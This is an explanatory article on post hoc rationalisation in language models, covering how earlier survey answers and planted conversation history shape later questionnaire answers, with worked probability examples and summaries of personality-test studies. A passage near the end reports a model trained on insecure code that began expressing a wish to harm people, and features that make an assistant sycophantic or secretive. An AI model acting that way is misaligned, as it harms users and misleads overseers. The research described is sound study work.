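# Post hoc rationalisation in language models: how earlier survey answers shape later ones

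## How a language model takes a questionnaire

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers now give the models questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, about personality, political opinion or values, and score the replies in the usual way. Some researchers want to describe the model, while others want a cheap substitute for human respondents. For example, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, generated about 10.8 million answers to 16 questions, using the profiles of 7,530 participants in an American election survey. Either way, the wording of the questions changes little. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes it as common practice to keep the original items and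 reformat them as prompts, the text that a researcher sends to the model.

When a model answers questions one after another in a single conversation, its later answers tend to agree with the earlier ones. It will also supply reasons for an answer it never gave if the conversation attributes that answer to it. *Post hoc rationalisation* means fitting later answers or reasons to an answer already in the conversation that they did not produce. This matters for questionnaires because psychologists treat agreement between items as a sign that the items measure something.

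### From text to a letter

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. At each step it assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A multiple-choice answer may take only one of these steps, while an essay takes many hundreds. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API*, a developer asks Claude, Anthropic's model, a multiple-choice question about the Latin name for ants. The developer writes the start of Claude's reply, "The answer is (", limits the output to one token, and gets back the letter C.

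Picking the token is called *sampling*, and it usually involves chance. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how much. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over every token on the list. Suppose that only the letters B and D are in play and that B scores one point higher. At T = 1 the software picks B about 73% of the time. At T = 2 that falls to 62%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 88%. At a temperature of 0 the software simply takes the likeliest token.

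Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that answers from commercial services vary even at temperature 0, which in principle removes chance altogether. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave a 120-item personality test to seven models from 2024 or earlier, three times each at temperature 0. When each item was asked on its own, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same score in all three runs on about 87% of the items and GPT-4-Turbo on 84%, while Gemini-1.5-Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B gave identical scores on every item. Researchers also can't always set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the parameters that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. A single run of a questionnaire is therefore one of several results that the same model could have produced, so a careful study repeats the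 questionnaire.

### What the model has in front of it

The *context window* is all the text a model can draw on when it produces its next word, including its own earlier answers. It is separate from the text developers used to train the model. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives sizes of up to a million tokens for current Claude models, so a questionnaire of ordinary length fits easily, and the model can still draw on its first answer when it reaches the last item.

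A language model receives a chat as one continuous text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, then on conversations. Each conversation is written as a single sequence, with special markers to show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. After this training, the model still works by continuing the sequence. If a programmer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. The model therefore receives its own earlier answers as labelled text, much as it receives the user's questions.

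Many services don't store that text between turns. Anthropic describes its interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every new message, though a beta option lets the server hold it for a few minutes. The earlier replies in the conversation need not have come from the model, and Anthropic tells developers that they may write some themselves. Experimenters do this to insert a *planted answer*, which is written as if the model had given it.

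A *session* is one conversation with its own context window. Answering questions does not change the numbers in the model that were set during training, so a new session keeps nothing from the last unless someone supplies it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, does this by loading up to 200 lines of notes from previous sessions into the context at the start. The model processes this "memory" afresh as text. In a study, it could carry information from one session into another. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) describes a procedure that disables memory and carry-over between contexts "where supported", so the researcher's control depends partly on the provider.

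Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. With some models, only the answers stay in the context for later questions, so a model at its tenth item may have its nine earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI tells developers to drop the reasoning from earlier turns once the model has given its final answer, in its guide to the text format of its gpt-oss models. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning by default in Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and removes it in older models.

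### Three items on trust, asked two ways

A short questionnaire meant to measure trust in other people might contain three statements, "You trust what people say", "You believe that others mean well" and "You distrust people". The first and last come from Sandhan and colleagues, who use them as a pair that should receive opposite answers. The second is added here for illustration. The respondent rates each statement by picking a letter on a five-point scale from A, "very accurate", to E, "very inaccurate". Graded scales like this are called *Likert* scales, after the psychologist Rensis Likert.

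"You distrust people" is a *reverse-keyed* item, meaning agreement with it indicates less of the trait. So A earns 1 point and E earns 5 on this item, while A earns 5 and E earns 1 on the other two. The trust score is the average of the three.

Under *isolated administration* the researcher asks each item in a new session. At the third item the model receives a marker that opens the user's turn, then the item, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The item might read:

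> Here is a statement about you: "You distrust people." How accurate is it? Reply with one letter. A: very accurate. B: moderately accurate. C: neither. D: moderately inaccurate. E: very inaccurate.

That is the whole text, and it would be identical whatever the model had answered to the other two items.

Under *cumulative administration*, the researcher asks all the items in one session. Suppose the model has answered B to the first two. At the third item, the text begins with "You trust what people say", followed by the question, its five options, the marker for the assistant's turn and the letter B. Next come "You believe that others mean well", the same question and options, the assistant's marker and another B. The text ends with "You distrust people", its options and a final assistant marker. The model has to continue this whole text with a letter.

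Sandhan and colleagues write the cumulative arrangement as rₜ = f(qₜ, Hₜ₋₁), where the answer r at step t depends on the current question q and the history H of all earlier questions and answers. In isolated administration, H is empty. Any effect of this history on a later answer is *carryover*, which can take two forms. *Content consistency* means that the later answer agrees in meaning with the earlier ones, which requires a different letter on a reverse-keyed item. *Format copying* means that the model repeats the same letter, whatever the item says.

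| Statement | Keying | Content consistency | Format copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| You trust what people say | direct | B, 4 points | B, 4 points |
| You believe that others mean well | direct | B, 4 points | B, 4 points |
| You distrust people | reversed | D, 4 points | B, 2 points |
| Average | | 4.0 | 3.3 |

If every item pointed the same way, both forms would give B, B, B and nobody could tell them apart. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) therefore requires reversed items in any questionnaire given to a language model, to separate an arbitrary pattern of answers from a consistent trend.

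Rereading earlier questions and answers nearly doubled the input in Kreutner and colleagues' 16-question survey with Llama-3.3-70B. The input was 4,288 tokens when each question had its own context and 8,216 when all of them shared one conversation, with 16 requests in both cases. If the questions were all about equally long, each earlier question and answer added about 33 tokens every time the model reread it. The team also tried a *battery*, in which one message holds all the questions and the model answers them in one reply. This used only 723 input tokens. A battery is also cumulative, but the model can see the later questions before it answers the first.

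Even when a model answers each questionnaire item separately, earlier conversation can still affect its answers. In *Stick to your role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) first had a model chat about chess, a joke or some other topic with a second copy of itself playing the user. They then added 40 items about personal values to the end of that conversation, each one separately, so no answer could affect another but the chat could affect them all. To measure the effect of this history, a researcher has to vary it and keep everything else the same. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) does this for a related comparison, between what a model reports about itself and how it then behaves in a task. One condition puts the questionnaire and the task in a single thread. The other sends them as independent requests, with the same model, sampling settings and assigned character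 but no shared history.

### Three things called post hoc rationalisation

If the model answered D to the third item above because of its two earlier Bs, that D is an example of *later answers fitted to earlier ones*. Nobody asked the model for a reason and it gave none, so the fitting is entirely in its choice of answers. For questionnaires, this sense of "post hoc rationalisation" matters most, because the fitting changes the scores.

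A researcher may also ask, "Why did you answer B?" The model will probably produce a fluent paragraph about the good in most people. It writes that paragraph after the B, with the B already in its context, so these are *reasons given after an answer*, and they may have had no part in producing it. Some formats, such as the one for gpt-oss, drop the original working from the text, so the model can construct an explanation only from the question and the letter. If the working is still there, the model can draw on it, but that alone doesn't show that the working produced the letter.

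A model may also write *reasoning that defends a conclusion already reached*. This can happen even when the reasoning comes before the answer. If two earlier answers of B have already made D almost certain for the current question, the reasoning that leads up to D did not decide the answer. The text alone cannot show whether this has happened. An experimenter would have to change the reasoning, or cut it short, and see whether the answer changes.

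None of these three uses of "rationalisation" requires the motive that the word suggests in people, such as the wish to look consistent. A program can produce all three behaviours by continuing text in which a speaker has taken a side, since writers mostly keep to one view from one sentence to the next.

### Agreement within a session and between sessions

Psychologists judge a scale partly by its *internal consistency*, which is how strongly its items agree with each other. Respondents who call themselves trusting on one item should do so on the others, once the scoring accounts for reversed items. Researchers usually report this as a single figure, Cronbach's alpha. *Test-retest stability* is how well scores from one session predict scores from another. Kovač and colleagues phrase one version of it as a question, "Does Jack always value Tradition more than Jane does?"

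Researchers who give people the same questionnaire twice wait some weeks between tests, partly in the hope that people will forget their first answers. A model in a new session keeps no memory of its earlier answers. But an identical prompt at temperature 0 mostly produces identical answers, so simply repeating the questionnaire is a weak test of a model. Kovač and colleagues instead compare a model's scores after different conversations, where a study of people would compare scores from different dates.

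Researchers use these checks to look for a *stable attitude*, a disposition to answer in a given direction that holds across sessions, wordings and item orders. Internal consistency is evidence of a stable attitude if each answer is a separate measurement of the same respondent, but that assumption may not hold under cumulative administration. A model might answer its first question about trust almost at random, choosing B in half of its sessions and D in the other half, and then keep its later answers consistent with the first. Its answers would agree perfectly within each session, but it would show no overall leaning across many sessions. A researcher who looks at only one session could not distinguish this model from one that is trusting every time. Agreement among a model's answers could therefore come from a disposition that existed before the first question or from the first answer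 itself.

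## Why text prediction produces answers that agree

A first answer can pull later ones into line because of how developers train language models. In *pre-training*, the stage that uses a huge collection of text, the developer feeds the model the start of a passage. Software then adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets more probability. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the trained model as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far. Training reduces the prediction error, and the standard measure of that error over a passage is

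L = −Σₙ log P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

A model that gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, while a model that gave it 0.1 adds 2.3. The formula has no term for consistency, which lowers the error only because most writers rarely contradict themselves within a document. Someone who praises a restaurant in the first paragraph, for example, seldom calls the food dreadful in the third. The earlier statement is therefore evidence about the later one, and a model that ignores it predicts worse.

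Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a writer who claims that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so the average writer's views are little help in predicting the next sentence. A good prediction depends on what else someone who made that claim would believe.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of statements A, one third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article listed ten statements that its single author believed. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling the authors, then had it generate new ones. Of these, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. The generated articles could contradict each other, but most were coherent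 on their own.

The network had also learned to tell the authors apart. A simple classifier identified the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, 89% of the statements it generated were A statements. So the network's estimate of the author affected the text it generated.

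This was a toy model, built on an older network design than current chatbots use, but Andreas cites a similar result from real text. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value high or low made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Real models also contradict themselves. A 2022 version of GPT-3 wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then that she had always made it for them as a child.

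### Two speakers and two answers

The argument has a short mathematical form. Let r₁ and r₂ be the answers to two questions in one session, and let z be the kind of speaker who is answering. The model cannot observe z. By the ordinary rules of probability,

p(r₂ | r₁) = Σ_z p(z | r₁) p(r₂ | z, r₁)

where the sum runs over every kind of speaker. Now assume that r₁ matters only for what it reveals about the speaker. If we already knew z, the first answer would tell us nothing more about the second, so r₁ drops out of the last term:

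p(r₂ | r₁) = Σ_z p(z | r₁) p(r₂ | z)

Bayes' rule gives the remaining term, p(z | r₁), as p(r₁ | z) p(z) divided by the sum of the same product over all kinds of speaker, where p(z) is how common each kind is before anyone has answered.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar formula to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. There, z is a "latent concept" behind a whole document, such as the pattern of a short biography. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes the formula as a sum, like the one above, and labels the two factors "infer latent" and "condition on the latent".

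Suppose there are two equally common speakers. The trusting one agrees with every statement on a trust questionnaire at a rate of 0.9, and the distrustful one at a rate of 0.1. For the moment, all the statements point the same way. At the first question the model has no evidence about the speaker, so the probability of agreeing is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Suppose the software happens to pick "agree". The probability that the speaker is the trusting one rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The probability of agreeing with the second statement is then

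0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the first answer had been "disagree", the probability of disagreeing again would also be 82%, so two answers in one session match 82% of the time. After two matching answers, the probability that the third matches is 89%, and it rises towards 90% with each further match.

In separate sessions, the model draws each answer independently at even odds, so answers from two sessions match only 50% of the time. The model had no attitude toward trust, positive or negative, before the first question.

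If each speaker agrees with every item at the same fixed rate, the match rate within a session exceeds the rate between sessions by twice the variance of those agreement rates across speakers. In the example, the variance is 0.16, so the gap is 0.32. If training had removed the distrustful speaker, the variance would be zero, and answers would match 82% of the time both within and between sessions.

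Temperature also affects the answers. If the trusting speakers made up 51% of the total, "agree" would be slightly more likely than "disagree" at the first question. At temperature 0, the software would pick "agree" in every session, so the model would always look trusting despite the nearly even split.

The rates 0.9 and 0.1 are invented, and the arithmetic is exact only for an idealised model. Xie and colleagues assumed that the model fits its training text perfectly, and they proved their results for documents generated by a simple kind of random process. They also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and removing the hidden concepts from the training text showed that this ability depended heavily on them. These results support the mechanism, but they don't show how large the effect is when a commercial chatbot takes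 a personality test.

### Twenty questions without an object

Shanahan and colleagues make the same point with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it through yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly chooses the object at the start. A chatbot told to think of an object can instead produce each answer to fit the earlier ones, without having chosen an object. At any point, many objects may still fit all the answers.

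They suggest checking this by asking the chatbot to reveal its object at the end of the game, then regenerating the reply. Sometimes it will name a different object that fits all the same answers, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this into a classroom exercise and compares it with the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version" of the game, in which the questions gradually determine the object.

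Shkolnikov (2026) tested this idea in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* by giving two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and telling them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have been holding a different choice in each run. Yet when Shkolnikov then asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten.

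He then let the software sample an answer and left it in the conversation. After that, the model's preference followed that answer in about 99% of cases. In this extreme version of the mixture example, chance decided the first answer and later answers rarely departed from it. The effect should be weaker for survey items, because a model questioned about a secret choice is being asked to repeat something, while agreeing that people mean well leaves some doubt about the next statement.

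Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran a related test on 17 models. They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, 2 and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If the model had picked a number in every trial and answered truthfully, the ten rates of "yes" would add up to one. For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.05, meaning that they almost always answered "no". One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but this seems to have been a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty.

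Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o play a long version of twenty questions about the size, weight and hardness of objects. It contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and only 13.5% of games reached 250 questions without a contradiction. The lack of a fixed object, which they blame for this, can't be the only cause. When they told the model the object at every step, the share of games without a contradiction rose only to 21%, so much of the inconsistency must have come from ordinary mistakes in comparing objects.

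*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a chatbot cannot keep a secret of this kind if it receives only the visible conversation. Suppose the words "cat" and "car" both fit the game so far, and the player guesses T. The host must say yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the model receives the same text in both cases, so its probability of saying yes is also the same and cannot be right for both words. The team documented failures in the chat versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

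The proof has two limits that matter for questionnaires. It does not apply when a model keeps its private reasoning from turn to turn, as recent Claude Opus models do by default, because the model can write the secret word there. It also assumes that the secret may differ from one game to the next. A model whose training had fixed a single word in its weights could use that word in every game and never contradict itself. A stable attitude would be like that fixed word, the same in every session and present before the first question. So the games show that a model can answer consistently without a prior commitment, but they do not rule out that it has one about trust or politics.

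### Other sources of agreement

Inference about the speaker is one possible source of agreement among survey answers. At least three others could produce much the same transcript.

**Format copying.** Models continue patterns in their prompts. Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 is most likely to continue with "Polish". Researchers call this *in-context learning* because the model picks up the task from its context window without any change to its weights. Shanahan and colleagues describe it as an ability to "carry on in the same vein". On a questionnaire, the model might continue the opinion expressed in earlier answers, or it might continue a run of B answers.

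In the example of the mixture formula, z was a kind of speaker, but z can be anything that stays the same through a document, including the rule that the answer is always B. The formula therefore predicts that answers will agree, but not whether they will agree in meaning or in option letter. Sandhan and colleagues found steadier answers under cumulative administration, which they attribute to in-context learning. They also report that Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B depended on the earlier answers more than the GPT models did. We can't tell from that finding alone which pattern the models were continuing.

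Reverse-keyed items can separate copying from inference about the speaker, because staying consistent in meaning then takes a different letter. Another test is to plant a run of Bs on unrelated statements, about poetry or tidiness, and then ask about trust. Copying would make B more likely on the trust question, whereas inference about the speaker would have much less effect, because liking poetry is weak evidence about trust. Sandhan and colleagues planted option C in a similar test.

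**Post-training towards one character.** A *base model* has only been through pre-training. In *post-training*, companies write or score replies and adjust the model's weights to make the replies they prefer more likely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model can imitate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the mixture, post-training changes p(z), the probability of each speaker before the first question. If nearly all of the probability goes to one speaker, the model will give similar answers in every session, whether or not it can see its earlier answers.

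Some developers aim for this consistency. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes post-training that builds traits and values into the weights to create "a stable base persona underneath every conversation". It contrasts this with telling a model to act as someone, which works surprisingly well but isn't stable.

Post-training could also teach a model to stick to whatever it has said, without teaching it any particular view, because people who score replies may mark down an assistant that contradicts itself during a conversation. A researcher could tell the two possibilities apart by comparing a base model with its post-trained version. If post-training gives the model one character, answers from different sessions should become more alike and the gap between the two match rates should shrink. If it rewards consistency within a conversation, answers within a session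 should become more alike and the gap should grow. Agreement within a session would increase in both cases, so measuring only that would not distinguish them.

Marks and colleagues collect evidence about characters in general rather than survey answers, but some of it bears on the mechanism. Researchers can break a model's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that respond to particular ideas, and the features found in a base model mostly carry over to the post-trained one. Some of them respond when people in ordinary text are being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers switched on such a feature, the Assistant began to behave in the same way. So the post-trained model still seems to draw on what it learned about kinds of people in pre-training, as the mixture account requires.

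In another of their examples, a model trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This broader change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code unprompted, which is an inference from one act to a kind of speaker. Here the inference took place in training and altered the weights, whereas an earlier survey answer alters only the context. They say they are unsure how complete their account is.

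**A disposition in the weights.** Training may have given the model a leaning that each answer expresses separately. Post-training towards one character can produce such a leaning, but so can pre-training. Many of the models that Huang and colleagues tested said "yes" to 7 more often than to any other number. One version of GPT-4o did so in about 60% of trials, and said "yes" to 6, the next most common number, in 20%. The model had not chosen a number in any session, yet the preference returned in new ones, so it must have come from the weights.

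This kind of leaning can exist alongside carryover. In the example of the two speakers, if 80% are trusting instead of half, the model agrees with the first statement 74% of the time. Answers from separate sessions match about 62% of the time, which is above the 50% expected at even odds and reflects a leaning towards trust. Answers from the same session match 82% of the time, and the extra 20 points come from the model fitting later answers to earlier ones. A researcher who finds either carryover or a leaning has therefore not ruled out the other.

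The table shows the answers we would expect from each source acting alone. The reverse-keyed item comes right after the model has answered B to two statements about trusting people.

| Source of agreement | Reverse-keyed item | Planted answer that goes against the model's usual leaning | Base and post-trained models | New session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference about the speaker | D | Later answers follow its meaning | Agreement in both | No link to the last session's answers |
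| Format copying | B | Later answers repeat its letter | Copying in both | No link to the last session's letters |
| Post-training towards one character | D, if the character is trusting | Later answers return to the character | Leaning appears or strengthens after post-training | Same leaning |
| Disposition from pre-training | D, if the disposition is trusting | Later answers ignore it | Leaning already in the base model | Same leaning |

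No single column separates all four rows. Reverse-keyed items mainly identify format copying, and new sessions separate the upper two rows from the lower two. Even a planted answer can mislead. A model might return to its usual answers because it has a firm disposition, or because the planted answer was too out of character for the model to treat it as evidence about the speaker.

### Agreement with no earlier answer in view

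An older experiment shows how much agreement can arise without any carryover. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) used number sequences with more than one correct continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19, if the rule is to multiply the position by four and add three, or with another 15, if the rule works on the binary digits of the numbers.

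The team used separate context windows to ask each model for the next number in a sequence and for the rule, then checked whether the rule produced the number. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the temperature was always 0. Neither answer was in the context when the model gave the other, so neither could have influenced the other.

| Model | Rule and number agreed | Expected if the model chose at random among valid answers |
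|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 15% |

The models tended to interpret an ambiguous sequence the same way in both contexts. This consistency must come from the weights together with what the two prompts had in common. Changing the instructions made little difference, even when the models were told to choose at random among the possible rules.

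Bartsch and colleagues then looked at the probabilities behind the answers, but only for text-davinci-003, because OpenAI did not release the probabilities for the other models. When it continued a sequence, the model usually gave the other correct numbers more probability than any wrong number. At temperature 0 the software never picks these alternatives, but at a higher temperature it sometimes would, and the number might then no longer fit the rule. The agreement in the table is therefore partly due to the temperature setting. When the team asked about rules in a multiple-choice version, the correct alternatives had higher probabilities than the wrong answers at most 30% of the time.

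The models date from 2023 or earlier, and number puzzles are very different from opinion questions. The study also doesn't show whether pre-training or post-training produced the agreement. The team included a base model, the original GPT-3, but it found the right rule for only 6% of the unambiguous sequences, and the team left it out of the consistency tests. They suspected that both stages of training contributed, and acknowledged that OpenAI might have trained the models directly for consistency.

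### What "only next-token prediction" explains

Next-token prediction helps explain why a language model's survey answers agree. A model can predict answers that fit together without having held an opinion beforehand. If the agreement arises this way, carryover should be strongest between items that tend to go together in what people write, which researchers can test. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to dismissing models as only predicting the next token, because such claims rarely specify what the models are supposed to lack.

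After a run of B answers, a model trained to predict text could continue the opinion they express or just repeat the letter B, since both patterns occur in text. We also can't infer from the training objective what happens inside the network. Andreas's network learned to represent each text's author because this helped it to predict, but another network might predict about as well by matching phrases. To find out which method a network uses, researchers have to examine its internal states or intervene on them, as Andreas did when he set the network's starting state.

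The phrase is also out of date for most of the models that researchers survey. A chatbot still produces its answer one token at a time, but post-training has changed what the probabilities mean. In a base model, a probability of 0.6 for "agree" is an estimate of how often a text like this one would continue that way. After post-training, it also depends on which replies the company rewarded. Bartsch and colleagues note that post-training may push a model to put most of its probability on a few answers. If it raised 60% to 99%, two separate sessions would give the same answer 98% of the time instead of 52%, although the model would lean the same way as before. Such a model would look stable in every new session that used the same wording, and only changing the wording or item order could show whether it still leaned that way under other conditions.

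## Asking items together, apart and in a different order

Sandhan and colleagues tested how much a model's personality scores depend on the details of the questionnaire. They ran the tests both with each item in its own session and with all the items in one session, where earlier questions and answers remained in the model's context. They used the 120 items of the Machine Personality Inventory, short descriptions of habits such as "love to daydream". The items measure the *Big Five*, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

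The team varied five details one at a time, with three versions of each: the order of the five options (forwards, backwards and scrambled), the temperature (0.5, 1 and 1.5), and the wording of the options, the instructions and the items. Each model took the test once with each version, so every comparison rests on three runs. The items always came in the same order, and the temperature was 0 except when the team varied it.

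The table gives the percentage of items that received the same score in all three runs, with isolated administration before each arrow and cumulative administration after it.

| Model | Temperature | Option wording | Option order | Instructions | Item wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41 → 72 | 12 → 70 | 12 → 59 | 26 → 21 | 72 → 60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 71 → 90 | 69 → 93 | 45 → 91 | 53 → 33 | 54 → 85 |
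| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 90 → 93 | 59 → 76 | 37 → 41 | 46 → 66 | 58 → 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72 → 68 | 25 → 34 | 24 → 43 | 26 → 33 | 28 → 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 → 24 | 39 → 46 | 8 → 26 | 39 → 17 | 55 → 51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88 → 94 | 49 → 83 | 33 → 36 | 13 → 77 | 47 → 73 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 46 → 58 | 62 → 37 | 54 → 67 | 43 → 43 | 54 → 63 |

Agreement across runs was higher with the history in 26 of the 35 comparisons, lower in eight and unchanged in one. One of the largest gains was GPT-4-Turbo's when the option order changed, where agreement rose from 45.0% without the history to 90.8% with it. Llama-3.1-8B's agreement fell from 40.0% to 24.2% with the history when the temperature changed. The team attributes such losses to small models making poor use of their context. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo lost 20 points when the instructions changed and the 405-billion-parameter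 Llama lost 25 when the option wording changed.

Option order was the only detail for which all seven models gained. The team rearranged the options but kept each letter's meaning, so A was "strongly agree" whether it came first or last. A model that answered B to the first item in every run and repeated it for the rest would have scored 100% on this measure.

A higher share of identical answers also doesn't guarantee more similar personality scores. A second measure compares the five trait scores across runs, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku it was lower with the history, whichever of the five details changed. When the item wording changed, including the history raised the share of identical answers from 28% to 65% but lowered the similarity of the trait scores from 83 to 66 on a 100-point scale. One possible reason is that stray answers in separate sessions go in different directions and partly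 cancel out in the average. In a single session, an early stray answer could pull many later ones the same way.

Sandhan and colleagues left DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, out of the main experiments because its results were erratic. With the history visible, the share of identical scores fell from 64% to 14% for the full model and from 23% to 20% for a smaller version. They report that the model sometimes tried to match its earlier answers, at other times looked for the pattern the user expected, and at others went with the majority of its previous choices. The main result therefore comes from models that answered without reasoning first, all of them from 2024 or earlier.

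### Steadier scores are not the same scores

The history also changed the scores. Sandhan and colleagues compared four models' answers to the same item with and without it. All four models' answers changed, GPT-3.5-Turbo's most and GPT-4-Turbo's second most, and these two models also had the largest changes in their Big Five profiles. So each arrangement produced its own fairly repeatable profile, and a researcher who used only one arrangement would not have seen that the other produced a different profile.

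To find out which profile was more accurate, the team had the GPT models answer a 44-item questionnaire as 32 fictional characters, from works such as *Harry Potter*, whose personalities people had already rated. The history made the characters' answers much more repeatable but only slightly more accurate. With it, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave identical answers across runs on 51% of items instead of 35%, and its average distance from the human ratings fell from 6.94 to 6.45. Random answers scored 8.21. On the team's other measure of agreement with the human ratings, random answers scored 67.4 and the best arrangement scored 68.9.

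In another experiment, Sandhan and colleagues let GPT-3.5-Turbo see only its most recent questions and answers, then gradually increased the number it could see. As they did, its scores approached those it gave with the full history, which they take as evidence of in-context learning. Some of this convergence was inevitable, since keeping every earlier question and answer is the same as keeping the full history. The experiment also can't show whether the model was staying consistent with an opinion or continuing a run of answer letters.

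Sandhan and colleagues then falsified the conversation history so that, at each new item, every earlier answer was option C. At temperature 0, the models had originally chosen C for only two or three of the 120 items. With the falsified history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose C for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to C completely. The team infers that the GPT models were still drawing on a personality of their own and that the other two were answering purely from the history.

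However, C is the midpoint of the scale, "neither accurate nor inaccurate". It scores 3 on every item, reverse-keyed or not, so a run of Cs gives no evidence that the respondent is trusting, tidy or anxious. A model that keeps choosing C is most likely copying the format, since the earlier answers express no opinion to agree with. It might instead be imitating someone who is neutral about everything, but this test can't distinguish the two because such a person would also answer C to reversed items. Planting B on direct items and D on reversed ones would be more informative, because those answers would express a view. The result also doesn't establish that the GPT models have a personality. It shows how often they chose each letter, but not whether their other 85 or so answers stayed the same.

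Agreement across runs is also weak evidence that the answers within a run are consistent. A model could answer B, "moderately accurate", to both "You trust what people say" and "You distrust people" in all three runs, contradicting itself each time. Sandhan and colleagues checked for this with 38 pairs of items that mean nearly the same thing and 73 pairs that should get opposite answers. The models handled the similar pairs well but struggled with the opposites. Format copying would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to agree with statements.

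### Can earlier answers make scores less stable?

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this study. The researchers gave several personality questionnaires to 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters and collected more than 2 million responses. Reordering the questions alone shifted the scores considerably. Even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Keeping the conversation history, which the researchers had expected to steady the answers, sometimes made them more variable. *LLMs and Personalities*, an earlier abstract from the same group, also reports that history "unexpectedly increased response variability".

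The two studies can both be right, because Sandhan and colleagues kept the items in the same order in all three runs. A model that starts with the same item at temperature 0 will usually give the same first answer and build up much the same history each time. Shuffling the items gives every run a different history, so the scores will vary more from run to run if earlier answers influence later ones.

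The two-speaker example from the mixture account shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model with no overall leaning responds to ten statements about trust, all worded in the same direction, at a temperature of 1. If each statement is presented in a separate session, the model is equally likely to agree or disagree with each one, so the share of "agree" answers averages 50%, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points between runs of the questionnaire. In a single session, the early answers determine which speaker the model continues as, and it agrees with either about 90% of the statements or about 10%. The average over many runs is still 50%, but the standard deviation rises to about 41 points. One run's score therefore predicts the next run's score less accurately, even though the answers within each run are more consistent.

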